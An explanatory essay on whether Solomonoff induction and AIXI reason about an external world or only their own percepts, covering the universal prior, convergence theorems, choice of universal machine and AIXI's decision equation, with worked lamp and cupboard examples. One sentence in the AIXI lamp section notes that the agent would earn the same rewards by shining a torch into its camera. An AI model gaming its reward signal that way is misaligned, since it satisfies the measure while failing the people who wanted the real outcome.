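# Do Solomonoff induction and AIXI reason about a world or only about their own observations?

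## What it means to say that a predictor knows only its observations

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical definition of an ideal predictor. Given any sequence of data, it returns a probability for each way the sequence might continue. It does this by running every possible computer program and weighing each one by its length and its record on the data so far. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and from 2000 Marcus Hutter developed AIXI from it, an idealised agent that uses the same kind of prediction to choose actions. Both need unlimited computing power, so neither could run on a real machine, but theorists use them as standards for judging real reasoners. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the typical question of what a robot will probably see next, given three years of pictures from its webcam.

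The robot moves through rooms and streets, but the predictor receives only pictures and can check its forecasts only against them. Some readers conclude that the stream of pictures is all there is for the predictor to know. Others answer that the programs which forecast pictures well compute rooms, streets and the behaviour of light, so the predictor does describe a world.

### Percepts, programs and weights

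A percept is one unit of input to the reasoner, such as a single camera frame. The percept stream is the sequence of percepts in time order, coded as a string of symbols, usually 0s and 1s. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, describes a robot with a camera that records 1920 by 1080 pixels at 32 bits of colour per pixel and 60 frames a second. Each percept is then about 66 million bits long, and the stream grows by about 4 billion bits every second.

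Almost any body of evidence can be written as a string of symbols for a predictor to continue. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat weather records and stock prices this way. They turn classification into the same task by writing each item next to its label and asking which symbol should follow the last item. Questions about events in the world need more translation. The Arbital dialogue replaces the question of whether Canada will invade the United States with the question of how probable it is, given everything the speaker has seen so far, that a news page with a headline reporting the invasion will appear before their eyes within the next 300 million seconds. The two questions can have different answers, since an invasion could go unreported and a newspaper could print a false headline. The suspicion that the predictor reasons only about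 observations starts with this substitution.

In this setting, a hypothesis is a program that reads the percepts so far and assigns a probability to each possible next percept, using whatever calculation its code contains. Its complexity is its length in bits. More exactly, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string or a distribution, called "program length" here, is the length of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal machine. Program length has little to do with how hard people find a theory, since, as the enthusiast in the dialogue points out, the differential equations of physics are easy to program even though they are difficult to teach.

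Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. After each percept, the reasoner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program had assigned to the percept, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A program that had assigned the percept zero probability has zero weight from then on.

In this example, a camera reports only whether a lamp is off (0) or on (1). We compare four programs as predictors of its reports, using made-up program lengths.

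| Program | Length | Share of weight at the start | Share after 0, 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every percept is a fair coin toss | 6 bits | 76% | 48.5% |
| Always 0 | 8 bits | 19% | 0% |
| 0 and 1 by turns | 10 bits | 4.7% | 48.5% |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, then 0 for ever | 14 bits | 0.3% | 3% |

The coin program is four bits shorter than the alternating program, so it starts with sixteen times the weight. It loses that lead after four percepts because it gives each of them a probability of only one half. The longest program and the alternating program have both made no mistakes, but the longest is four bits longer, so it stays at a sixteenth of the alternating program's weight as long as the two agree. For the fifth percept, the reasoner averages all the forecasts by weight and expects a 0 with a probability of about 76%. Solomonoff's predictor does the same with every program at once, and its starting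 assignment of probabilities to strings is called the universal prior.

None of these four programs simulates a lamp. A fifth program could simulate a room, a timer, a bulb and a camera, and output the camera's signal. If it were 300 bits longer than the alternating program and made the same forecasts, its initial weight would be smaller by a factor of 2^300, and that ratio would never change. So for a stream this simple, the program without a simulated world has more weight. For a stream of 66-million-bit frames, the shortest program that predicts the frames correctly might be one that simulates a room.

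### Three questions about one thermometer

The claim is that a reasoner of this kind predicts its percepts and treats the world at most as an aid in predicting them. Rob Bensinger states this claim most sharply in *The Problem with AIXI*, a 2014 dialogue on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He writes that an AIXI-like reasoner "treats its perceptual stream as its universe" and that the external world is only a latent variable, a quantity assumed in order to predict others.

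People often confuse three questions: what the reasoner's score depends on, what its hypotheses describe, and what its user must believe exists. An ordinary weather model shows the difference. Suppose a town runs a computer model of the atmosphere. Each noon a clerk compares the forecast with the reading from a single thermometer on the town hall roof, and the town judges the model only by this comparison.

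The score depends only on thermometer readings. If the model wrongly puts a storm over an empty stretch of sea, the mistake doesn't affect the score unless its effects reach the roof. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the usual score for sequences of 0s and 1s, the log loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to each outcome that occurred, added up over the sequence. In the lamp example, with logarithms to base 2, the forecast of 76% for a 0 gives a loss of 0.4 bits if a 0 arrives and about 2 bits if a 1 arrives. Only forecasts and outcomes enter the formula, so two predictors with identical forecasts get identical scores even if they compute those forecasts differently.

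The model describes an atmosphere. Its variables are pressure, humidity and wind in thousands of grid cells, nearly all of them far from the town, and one line of its code picks out the temperature at the town hall. A rival model might average the past week's readings with those from the same date in earlier years, and that model would describe only readings. The two could do equally well on the clerk's chart, so nobody can tell from the scoring rule alone whether a model describes a world.

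The contents of a predictor don't determine what its user believes. A clerk who relies on the averaging formula no doubt believes in the atmosphere, although the formula has no term for it. Another clerk might trust the grid model's noon temperatures but regard the grid cells as only a means of calculation.

Rathmanner and Hutter write that a hypothesis needs no underlying mechanism. It only has to give a probability distribution over observations, given previous observations. They grant that someone interested in metaphysics might want to know the true nature of the universe, but they are concerned with an agent that has to make good decisions. They argue that such an agent can predict well without first working out which distribution is true. Yet the same treatise introduces universal induction as a search for "the true governing process behind our entire reality", one that includes all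 possible worlds "in a certain sense". These claims are compatible if the earlier ones are about what good prediction requires and the last is about what the set of hypotheses contains.

The same program can be read as a rule of prediction or as a description of a world. The sceptic in the Arbital dialogue says that a program that turns past video frames into expectations about the next one looks like a way the predictor could be, and asks in what sense it is a way the world could be. The enthusiast replies that both readings are legitimate and offers two rules for guessing the colour of the next ball out of a barrel. After M white and N green balls, Laplace's rule of succession gives white a probability of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2), and the other rule gives (10 − M) / (20 − M − N). After three white balls and one green, these probabilities are 67% and 44%.

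Someone who knew that the barrel had started with ten balls of each colour would use the second rule. Laplace's rule suits a process with a fixed but unknown bias, where every possible bias was equally likely at the start. Each rule therefore corresponds to a kind of world, and the enthusiast concludes that there is no sharp distinction between rules for predicting the world and rules for how the world behaves. The sceptic objects that a description of the world is not the world itself.

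The objection is somewhat persuasive for examples this small. The expression (10 − M) / (20 − M − N) does not specify whether the balls are in a barrel or a bag, or whether there are balls at all, so the reader has to assume the barrel. A program that computed a position for every ball, including those that nobody ever draws, would more plausibly describe a barrel. How much of a world a hypothesis describes therefore depends on what its code computes to produce a forecast, which cannot be determined from the forecasts alone.

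### Phenomenalist and Cartesian

A phenomenalist hypothesis specifies only which percepts will occur. A physicalist hypothesis describes a world that includes the reasoner and parts that nobody observes. The town's averaging formula is phenomenalist. The grid model would become physicalist if it also covered the town hall, the thermometer and the computer that runs the model.

The grid model's hypotheses are not phenomenalist, but as they stand they leave that computer out, which is a different shortcoming. They are Cartesian, a term taken from Descartes's separation of mind from body, meaning that the reasoner's own computation lies outside the world they describe. The reasoner is like someone playing a video game. The game has rooms off the screen with creatures moving about in them, so a player who works out its rules learns about much more than the picture. But the player's brain is not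 in the game, and nothing that happens there can injure it. Similarly, the grid model can forecast a flood in the town but cannot represent that the flood will short-circuit the machine and end the forecasts.

The opposite combination, a phenomenalist hypothesis that doesn't put the reasoner outside what it describes, is also possible, though less familiar. For example, the percept stream could include readings from the predictor's own memory and processor as well as camera frames. A hypothesis could then be a rule that relates later percepts to those readings, such as that the frames get coarser when the memory fills up. This rule covers the reasoner's computation, at least as far as the readings do, and still assumes nothing that no one perceives.

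So evidence for one charge is not necessarily evidence for the other. *The Problem with AIXI* contains both. Besides the remark about the perceptual stream, Bensinger writes that Solomonoff's predictor treats the world as a "qualia factory", a complicated mechanism that produces experiences, on the far side of a barrier that only sensory bits and action bits can cross. A factory is more than its products, so the image fits a reasoner that describes a world and leaves itself out of it. It therefore supports the Cartesian charge, which critics have made against AIXI since 2014, better than it supports the phenomenalist one.

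### Who answers yes and who answers no

*Solomonoff's solipsism*, a short post by Bensinger, argues most plainly that the predictor reasons only about its own observations. It spreads all its probability over one-dimensional sequences of states, and so gives no probability to the existence of anything beyond them. Bensinger considers this a flaw and wants a different theory of induction. The physicist Markus Müller deliberately adopts this restriction. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), he proposes that the foundations of physics should start from the question of what one should expect to experience next, and should stop putting "what is the case in the world?" at the centre. He keeps that order in the revised *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), which begins with quantum theory and reads it as guidance for an agent.

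Those who answer no mostly point to the programs. In Bensinger's dialogue, a fictional defender of AIXI objects that any physically minded reasoner we could build would be computable, so AIXI's programs already include whatever that reasoner can think. Commenters on *Solomonoff's solipsism* accuse the post of confusing a program with its output. One notes that a hypothesis can consist of simple laws for an eternal universe and still predict that the stream of observations will soon end, because in that universe the camera is about to fail. Another commenter concedes that a shorter program might predict the same stream without modelling a wider reality, but suspects that a model of the universe plus a fixed-size "you are here" is close to the shortest possible program.

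## Solomonoff's predictor, 1964 to 1978: what a hypothesis is and what the theorems guarantee

### One long string

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, posed induction as the problem of extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols that contains all the information the induction will use. Someone forecasting tomorrow's rain, for example, would include past rainfall, barometer readings and anything else they knew that might help. Solomonoff offered four models. In one of them, a Bayesian model, the prior probability of a sequence depends on how long an input a universal Turing machine needs to print it. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, and a universal one can imitate any other if its input includes a description of that machine. Solomonoff thought it likely, but not certain, that the first of his models was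 equivalent to the other three, and he presented few rigorous results. According to Gács and Vitányi's *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (2011), his papers attracted little attention until the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who had reached similar conclusions independently, began to cite them in 1968.

In *Notes on Scientific Method*, Solomonoff writes that his method is essentially that of Rudolf Carnap, a founder of logical positivism. As Solomonoff describes it, Carnap used a long string of symbols to represent each possible universe, rather than the evidence. With two symbols and strings of length 20, there are 2^20 universes, or about a million. Carnap assigned a probability to each universe and predicted by computing the probabilities of continuations. Carnap felt that science could, strictly speaking, do without laws, because the probability function was enough.

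The calculation is the same whether the string is a whole universe or the evidence a reasoner has collected. One can ask what produced the evidence, whereas a string that is the whole universe leaves nothing else to describe. The 1964 paper treats the string as information for an induction, which allows that question but doesn't require an answer.

Carnap wrote in 1966 that no computer could take in the relevant observations and produce a system of laws to explain them, though one might calculate the probability of a given prediction (quoted in Sterkenburg 2018, *Universal Prediction*). Solomonoff's predictor also outputs only probabilities, but it gets them by running all programs, and Solomonoff expected such methods to find general laws as well. In his 1986 paper *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, he compares the process to the way Kepler's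 laws compress Tycho Brahe's data on planetary motion. On this comparison, a law is a short code for a table of observations, and the predictor can use it whether or not it is also true of the planets.

### A machine that cannot take back its output

The machine in Solomonoff's 1986 paper has three tapes. The input tape holds the program, a string of 0s and 1s, which the machine reads one bit at a time without moving back. The machine uses the work tape for intermediate calculations, and it can move along this tape in both directions and read, write and erase any number of times. It can only add symbols to the end of the output tape. Theorists call this a monotone machine because it can extend its output but can't change what it has already written.

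The machine reads some input, calculates on the work tape, perhaps prints a symbol, and either calculates further or reads more input. If it has printed 010 after reading a certain input, then any longer input that begins with that input also produces output beginning with 010. This suits a stream of percepts, because a camera frame that has arrived stays in the record. The machine also allows programs that never finish, such as one that alternates between printing 0 and 1 forever.

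Now let a fair coin supply the input, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine, fed in this way, prints an output that begins with x. To calculate it, we list the minimal programs for x. These are the inputs that make the machine print x, possibly followed by more symbols, and that contain no shorter initial part which already does so. The coin produces a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). No minimal program is the beginning of another, so the machine can't receive two of them in the same run, and we can simply add up their probabilities:

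M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p for x.

A string therefore has a high prior probability if it has a short program, and each further program for it adds to the total.

We can work through this by hand on a toy monotone machine that is far from universal and responds to only four kinds of input.

| Input begins with | What the machine prints | Probability of such an input |
|---|---|---|
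| 1 | A copy of every later input bit | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 and 1 by turns, for ever | 1/4 |
| 001 | 0 for ever | 1/8 |
| 000 | 0, 1, 0 and then nothing more | 1/8 |

Suppose the stream so far is 010. The input 1010 prints it by copying and has probability 1/16. The input 01 prints it as the start of an alternating sequence and has probability 1/4. The input 000 prints it and then prints nothing more, and has probability 1/8. So M(010) is 7/16. For the string 0101, the copying program needs one more bit, which halves its probability to 1/32, while the alternating program still needs only two bits. M(0101) is therefore 9/32. Only copying can produce 0100, so M(0100) is 1/32.

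The predictor's probability for a next bit b is the ratio M(xb)/M(x). Here it is 9/14 (64%) for a 1 and 1/14 (7%) for a 0. The other 29% belongs to the input 000, which prints no fourth symbol. Because some programs print x and then run for ever without printing anything else, the sum of M(x0) and M(x1) can be less than M(x), which makes M a semimeasure rather than a probability measure. Nobody can fix this by excluding such programs in advance, since no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will print again.

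Solomonoff dealt with the gap by rescaling. He divided M(x1) by M(x0) + M(x1), which in the toy example gives 90% for a 1 and leaves 10% for a 0. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes an alternative that leaves M as it is and treats the missing 29% as the probability that the string ends here. Some later writers interpret this as the probability that the reasoner dies.

### Programs or distributions

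Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the theory rigorous in 1970 and 1971. In his framework, we can also describe M as a weighted average of probability assignments. When the toy machine's input begins with 1, the machine copies coin flips, so its output is a series of fair coin flips. We can then write M(x) as 1/2 times the probability of x under a fair coin, plus 1/4 times its probability under strict alternation, plus 1/8 times its probability under constant 0, plus 1/8 times its probability under "0, 1, 0 and then the end". For 010 this gives 1/16 + 1/4 + 0 + 1/8, which is again 7/16.

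For a universal machine, the average runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure ν is lower semicomputable if some algorithm can produce a rising series of estimates that approaches ν(x) from below, although it may never reveal how close it has come. The usual form of the average is

ξ(x) = sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x) over all such ν,

where K(ν) is the program length of ν. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, note that M and ξ agree up to a multiplicative constant. They also divide the programs behind M into deterministic ones and samplers, which read their code from the start of the input and treat the rest as random bits. The copying inputs of the toy machine are samplers. When we list programs, 1010 and 1011 are two separate entries, each with its data written out inside it. When we list distributions, both belong to the fair coin.

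The predictor's hypotheses differ depending on whether we use the list of programs or the list of distributions. In the earlier lamp example, one program simulates the room and the other just alternates 0 and 1. In the list of programs, these are two hypotheses with different inner workings and different weights. In the list of distributions, they are a single hypothesis, strict alternation, which includes nothing about the room and whose weight depends on the shortest program for it. Every hypothesis in the list of distributions is phenomenalist by definition. Some entries in the list of programs compute a world, but whether the short, heavily weighted ones do is a separate question.

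Sterkenburg states a representation theorem that makes the two lists mathematically equivalent. Universal monotone machines fed with coin flips yield exactly the functions that one can get by averaging over all lower semicomputable semimeasures with computable weights. Even a complete table of M's values therefore wouldn't show whether the predictor considers worlds or only distributions. Anyone who says that it does one or the other is relying on something besides M, such as how a particular machine would carry out the calculation.

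### The convergence theorem

The main guarantee concerns forecasts, and Solomonoff published its proof in 1978. Suppose that the data come from a probability distribution μ that a program of b bits can describe to the universal machine. At each step, compare the probability that μ gives to a 1 with the probability that the rescaled M gives to it. Square the difference and add up the squares over the first n steps. In the form that Solomonoff gave in 1986, the expected total satisfies

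E [ sum of (M(next bit is 1) − μ(next bit is 1))² ] < b ln √2,

where both probabilities are conditional on the bits so far and E is the average over the sequences that μ generates. The right-hand side doesn't contain n, so the limit is the same for a thousand steps and for a trillion.

For a μ of 1,000 bits, the limit is 1,000 × 0.3466, or about 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so we should expect at most about 34,700 forecasts to be wrong by 0.1 or more, however long the stream. Errors of 0.5 or more add at least 0.25 each, so we should expect fewer than 1,400. The theorem doesn't restrict when the errors occur. The predictor could make nearly perfect forecasts for years and then do badly for a while, when a part of the pattern that had not yet affected the data begins to.

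A webcam's stream needs a much longer description. If a program of a billion bits describes the stream's distribution, the expected number of bits whose predicted probability is off by at least 0.1 is below 35 billion. At 4 billion bits a second, that is about nine seconds of video in total, possibly scattered over many years. But these errors are for single bits, and a frame has 66 million bits, so small errors can add up to a poor forecast of a whole frame.

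The proof has three steps. First, the machine's input can begin with the b-bit description of μ and continue with random bits, so M dominates μ, meaning that M(x) is at least 2^(−b) times μ(x) for every string x. Second, the total log loss of M therefore exceeds that of μ by at most b bits on any sequence. Here b is 1,000, so the limit in natural logarithms is b ln 2, or about 693. Third, if μ generates the data, the expected extra loss at each step is at least twice the expected squared error, by Pinsker's inequality. The total expected squared error is therefore at most half of 693, or about 347.

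Only the last step assumes that μ is the true source. The limit on extra log loss holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. Sterkenburg's thesis names both kinds of guarantee. A method is universally reliable if it predicts almost as well as someone who knew the actual source of the data, whatever that source is. It is universally optimal if it predicts almost as well as any other method on any data. Neither standard requires the method to find out what the source is like beyond the stream.

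The missing probability is also limited. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff states that its expected sum over all steps is at most k ln 2, where k is the complexity of the true distribution. If k is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693, so the missing probability must become small at nearly all steps of a long stream from a computable source.

The assumption that some program describes μ is substantial. It would hold for every possible stream if all of nature were computable, but Sterkenburg considers that claim hard to evaluate. It can fail even for a biased coin, if no finite program specifies the bias. Solomonoff concedes that most statistical models have parameters with infinitely many bits and that his analysis needs some modification for such models.

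Troiani and Murfet give a bound for such cases. For each computable statistical model, they construct a sampler that picks a small region of the parameter space at random, prints data according to the region's centre, and gradually narrows the region. The sampler assigns each string a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the full Bayesian model's. For a coin whose bias lies between 10% and 90%, M's log loss after n tosses then exceeds that of the best fixed bias by about half the logarithm of n, plus a constant. This extra loss grows slowly, and the logarithmic term is about 10 bits after a million tosses. The example also shows that a familiar scientific hypothesis, such as "this coin has some fixed bias", can correspond to a great many minimal programs whose weights add up.

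### Worlds that the data never separate

The convergence theorem is about the distance between two series of forecasts, so it does not help distinguish worlds that lead to the same forecasts. Suppose a camera faces a locked cupboard that contains a teapot in one world and is empty in the other. Nobody will ever open it, and nothing inside it affects the light that reaches the camera. Programs for the two worlds then induce the same μ, so the ratio between their weights never changes, as with the two lamp programs. If the program for the empty cupboard is 20 bits shorter, it still has about a million times the weight of the other after a century of video.

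This holds only if the contents can never make a difference to the stream. If someone might open the door in front of the camera, the two worlds give different probabilities to what the camera will then show, so they count as two hypotheses even on the list of distributions. The predictor then assigns definite probabilities to what is in the cupboard and can revise them when the door opens. Things currently out of sight are therefore beyond the predictor's data only if they could never show up in the stream.

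The theorem doesn't guarantee that the reasoner will settle on the true distribution. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a series of bits. The true one treats every bit as a fair coin toss. The false one gives the first bit a 60% chance of being 1 and treats all later bits as fair tosses. If they start with equal weights and the first bit is 1, the false hypothesis then has about 55% of their combined weight and the true one has about 45%. From then on they make identical forecasts, so the false hypothesis stays ahead forever. This is consistent with the theorem because it doesn't make the predictions any worse. Good forecasts require only that the weight end up on hypotheses that match μ about what comes next, and those hypotheses can differ about the past and about anything unobservable.

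### The choice of machine

These program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate another by running an interpreter of some fixed length, say c bits, so a program of b bits for one machine becomes a program of at most b + c bits for the other. This is the invariance theorem. If μ takes 1,000 bits on one machine and the interpreter takes 500, switching machines raises the limit on the total squared error from 347 to at most 520. If μ generates the data, the predictors based on the two machines both still converge on μ with probability one.

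In the short run, the choice of universal machine can greatly affect predictions. Neth considers a stream of ten 0s. In an ordinary programming language, "print 0 for ever" is a shorter program than "print ten 0s and then 1s for ever". But one can design a universal machine with different basic operations, on which the program that switches to 1s is shorter. Neth calls such a machine "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. A predictor based on a gruesome machine may well expect a 1 after the ten 0s, and the definition of M allows such a machine.

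Solomonoff replies that with a lot of data the probabilities depend relatively little on the machine, and that data on unrelated matters also help. Sterkenburg points out that this depends on choosing the two machines before letting the data grow, in which case the average difference per symbol between the program lengths goes to zero. If we fix the data first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge, which the convergence theorem permits because it allows exceptions of probability zero.

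More data don't help at all with things that can never be observed. The program for the empty cupboard might be 20 bits shorter on one machine, while the program for the full cupboard might be 20 bits shorter on another machine that has a built-in command for teapots. Reasoners using the two machines will come to agree about every frame of the video, as far as these two programs go, but their odds on the teapot will always differ by a factor of 2^40, about a trillion. The standard defence of an arbitrary choice of machine is that evidence makes the choice unimportant, but this is true only of M's predictions about the stream. Anyone who treats the programs' weights as beliefs about the unobserved world has to argue for a particular machine.

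### How well the theorems justify the method

Advocates consider the results a major advance on the old problem of where a valid prior comes from. Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that Solomonoff partially resolved this problem, because one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. He notes, however, that this distribution is incomputable.

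Sterkenburg's chapter of March 2026 treats the caveat as a much more serious problem. He starts from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Carnap. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and choosing as the next bit one to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern, and Solomonoff's predictor escapes this argument only because no computer can run it.

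With Levin's semimeasures, an algorithm can approach M(x) from below, but a forecast is a ratio of two such values. As the estimates of both rise, the ratio can move up or down, so the user never knows whether the latest figure is better than the one before. The user has to stop somewhere to issue a forecast. If the user follows a computable rule for when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Neth derives a dilemma from the same difficulty. Defenders answer the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that the predictors converge, and the complaint about incomputability by pointing to computable approximations. But the approximations do not always converge with one another, so defenders cannot combine the two answers.

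If we accept an incomputable method, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer M to a plain average over all computable probability measures, which Solomonoff had already included among his models in 1964. That average also learns every computable pattern, and it has no missing probability to explain. Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method can be universal and that every usable method must make restrictive assumptions about its data. He also finds the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal nearly empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time.

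Sterkenburg's argument about simplicity bears most directly on what the predictor can tell us about a world. He argues that the proof of reliability uses only dominance, the fact that M(x) never falls below a fixed fraction of μ(x), and that M has this property however we describe it. He therefore rejects many readers' view that the theorems show shorter programs deserve more belief. We could replace the fair coin with one that produces a 1 90% of the time. Two inputs of the same length would then have very different probabilities, 35% for ten 1s and one in ten billion for ten 0s. By the representation theorem, suitable universal machines fed with this coin yield the same set of predictors as those fed with the fair coin.

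The objection seems sound as far as the theorems go. Whatever justification they give for M rests on its forecasts, so they give no reason to prefer the shorter of two programs with the same forecasts. A reasoner who concludes that the cupboard is empty because the program without a teapot is shorter may be right, but needs a separate argument that simplicity is a guide to truth.

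## AIXI and its environments, from 2000: adding actions to the stream

Solomonoff's predictor only receives data. It can't act, and its forecasts don't affect what comes next. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter built an agent around the same kind of prediction. He called it the AIξ model, after the Greek letter for the universal mixture, and suggested writing it as AIXI where Greek letters aren't available.

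### Taking turns

In each cycle, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment returns a percept, which for AIXI consists of an observation and a number called the reward. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards. In Hutter's chess example, each cycle is one move, and the reward is 1 when the agent wins a game and 0 otherwise. An agent that considered only the next reward would play very badly, because almost every move earns 0.

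In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter represents the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape, and the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other can't read, which Hutter says contains its own "secrets". The formalism can therefore represent facts about the environment that the agent doesn't perceive.

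Hutter imagines an agent with a video camera for input and a monitor for output, about 2^16 bits of action and percept per cycle, and a lifetime of up to 2^32 cycles, or about 4 billion. There are 2^65536 possible combinations of action and percept, so hardly any will occur twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which learn from rewards, work well only if the environment has few states or if the method can treat many states as alike. Hutter instead takes the complete history of actions and percepts as the state, and remarks that "Every moment in the universe is unique!" The current state in AIXI's equation is therefore a record of the agent's own inputs and outputs.

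### No percept may depend on a later action

AIXI's hypotheses are chronological environments, in which each percept depends on past percepts and the actions taken so far. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) requires that if two action sequences agree up to time t, the environment gives any sequence of percepts up to time t the same probability under both. Wyeth and Hutter meet this condition in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by using a universal machine that reads only the actions up to time t before it writes the percept for time t.

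Suppose a hypothesis broke the rule by making the first percept depend on the second action. The environment would have to read the second action before writing the first percept, but the agent chooses its second action only after reading the first percept. Each machine would wait for the other, and the interaction would stop. Planning would also fail, because an agent choosing its second action treats the first percept as fixed, and it couldn't do so if its choice still affected that percept's probability.

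*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which describes a practical program based on AIXI, calls it a natural constraint that an action has no effect on earlier percepts. The constraint rules out nothing else. An environment can respond to an action a million cycles later, or predict the agent's next action from its earlier ones and prepare for it, as a good chess opponent does.

### From M to a prior over environments

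To obtain AIXI's prior, we give the monotone machine behind M a second input tape with the agent's actions on it. The coin flips still supply the program, which we now call q. For any fixed sequence of actions, the prior probability of a sequence of percepts is

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all q that print e₁…eₜ when given a₁…aₜ.

ξ assigns a probability to the percepts, left of the double bar, given the actions on the right, but assigns none to the actions themselves. If every program ignored the action tape, ξ would reduce to M.

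As with M, some probability can be missing, but Hutter notes that the amount can now vary with the action. For example, if a program produces output after every look but runs forever without output after a press, more probability is missing for pressing than for looking.

Hutter also shows that ξ equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted average over all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. As in Solomonoff's theory, we can therefore list the hypotheses either as programs or as distributions. But each distribution now gives probabilities of percepts for every possible sequence of actions, including those the agent never takes. Even a phenomenalist hypothesis must therefore include conditional claims, such as "if the agent looks, the percept will be 1."

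### The equation

In cycle k, with a planning horizon at cycle m, AIXI takes the action aₖ that gives the largest value to

Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

Here Σ(e) sums over all possible values of the percept e, max(a) is the largest value any action a can give, and r is the reward in a percept. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the model in one such line and warns readers not to expect to understand it fully from that line. The line is easier to read from right to left.

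The last factor is calculated for one possible future, which specifies an action and a percept for every cycle from now to the horizon. We append this future to the actual history and add up the weights of all programs that print exactly the percepts in this combined sequence when given its actions. A program that got any past percept wrong contributes nothing. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) points out that eliminating such programs leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. All the programs in the sum are deterministic, but *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains that the sum still covers noisy environments, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

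Next, we multiply this weight by the total reward in the imagined future. We then work backwards from the horizon. For each possible last action, we add up the results over all possible last percepts, and we keep the action with the highest total. We do the same for the cycle before, and so on until we reach the present. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent will know the percept eₖ when it chooses aₖ₊₁, but not when it chooses aₖ.

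After AIXI acts and receives a real percept, it repeats the calculation with the longer history. The result depends slightly on the choice of universal machine, but Hutter considers the horizon the only significant arbitrary element.

### A lamp in another room

Suppose an agent has two actions. "Press" toggles a lamp in another room, and "look" shows the lamp through a camera. A press always returns the percept 0. A look returns 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. The lamp is off at first, so the actions press, press, press, look return 0, 0, 0, 1.

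During the three presses, the lamp went on, off and on again, while the percept stayed at 0. One program for this environment keeps a bit on its work tape, flips it at every press and prints it whenever the agent looks. Because the machine can't move back along the action tape to count the presses when the agent looks, the program has to keep the bit through all three presses, even though the percepts don't show it during that time.

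However, a simpler rule, which prints 0 for a press and 1 for a look, also fits these four cycles. If this rule takes 9 bits and the program with the stored bit takes 12, the rule has eight times the weight. If we ignore all other programs, the rule has probability 8/9 and the program with the stored bit has probability 1/9. The agent presses a fourth time and receives another 0. Three cycles remain, and each percept of 1 brings a reward of 1. AIXI compares the following possibilities.

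| Next action | Percept | Probability | Best two actions after that | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 1 | 8/9 | Look, look | 3 |
| Look | 0 | 1/9 | Press, look | 1 |
| Press | 0 | 1 | Look, look | 2 |

Looking has an expected reward of 8/9 × 3 + 1/9 × 1, or about 2.8, and pressing has an expected reward of 2, so AIXI looks. A fixed plan to look three times would have a slightly lower expected reward, about 2.7, because it would not change based on the result of the first look.

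The lamp is off after four presses, so the look returns 0. This eliminates the simpler rule, and AIXI presses again, looks and receives its reward. The two looks also eliminate every other rule that uses only the current action and the previous cycle. The agent had just pressed and received a 0 before each look, but the first look returned 1 and the second returned 0. Only a program that retains something from earlier cycles can predict both results.

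*AIXIjs* (2017), which demonstrates agents of this kind in small simulated worlds, has the same structure in its code. One function takes the agent's action and changes the environment's state, which is generally hidden, and another generates the percept. The software also saves the states of the environments in the agent's mixture before the agent simulates a plan, and restores them afterward.

AIXI's equation, however, uses only a program's length and what it prints in response to the actions. The stored bit is not in the equation and matters only through its effect on later percepts. AIXI acts the same way whether we interpret the bit as "the lamp is on" or as "the number of presses so far is odd".

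The agent also gains nothing by turning on a lamp that it won't see again. If the lamp is off and one cycle remains, a press and a look are equally good because both earn 0. A press would leave the lamp on, but no percept before the horizon would show this. Someone who wanted the lamp on for a plant would have to make some percept depend on whether it was on. Even then, the agent would earn the same rewards by shining a torch into the camera.

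### What an agent may never find out

Solomonoff's convergence theorem carries over to ξ. If a computable environment produces the percepts, then with probability one the forecasts approach the true probabilities for the actions that the agent takes. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof. To choose well, however, the agent also needs good forecasts for actions that it considers and rejects, and he points out that the theorem does not guarantee these. An agent that always presses and never looks might forecast every 0 perfectly without learning whether the switch does anything.

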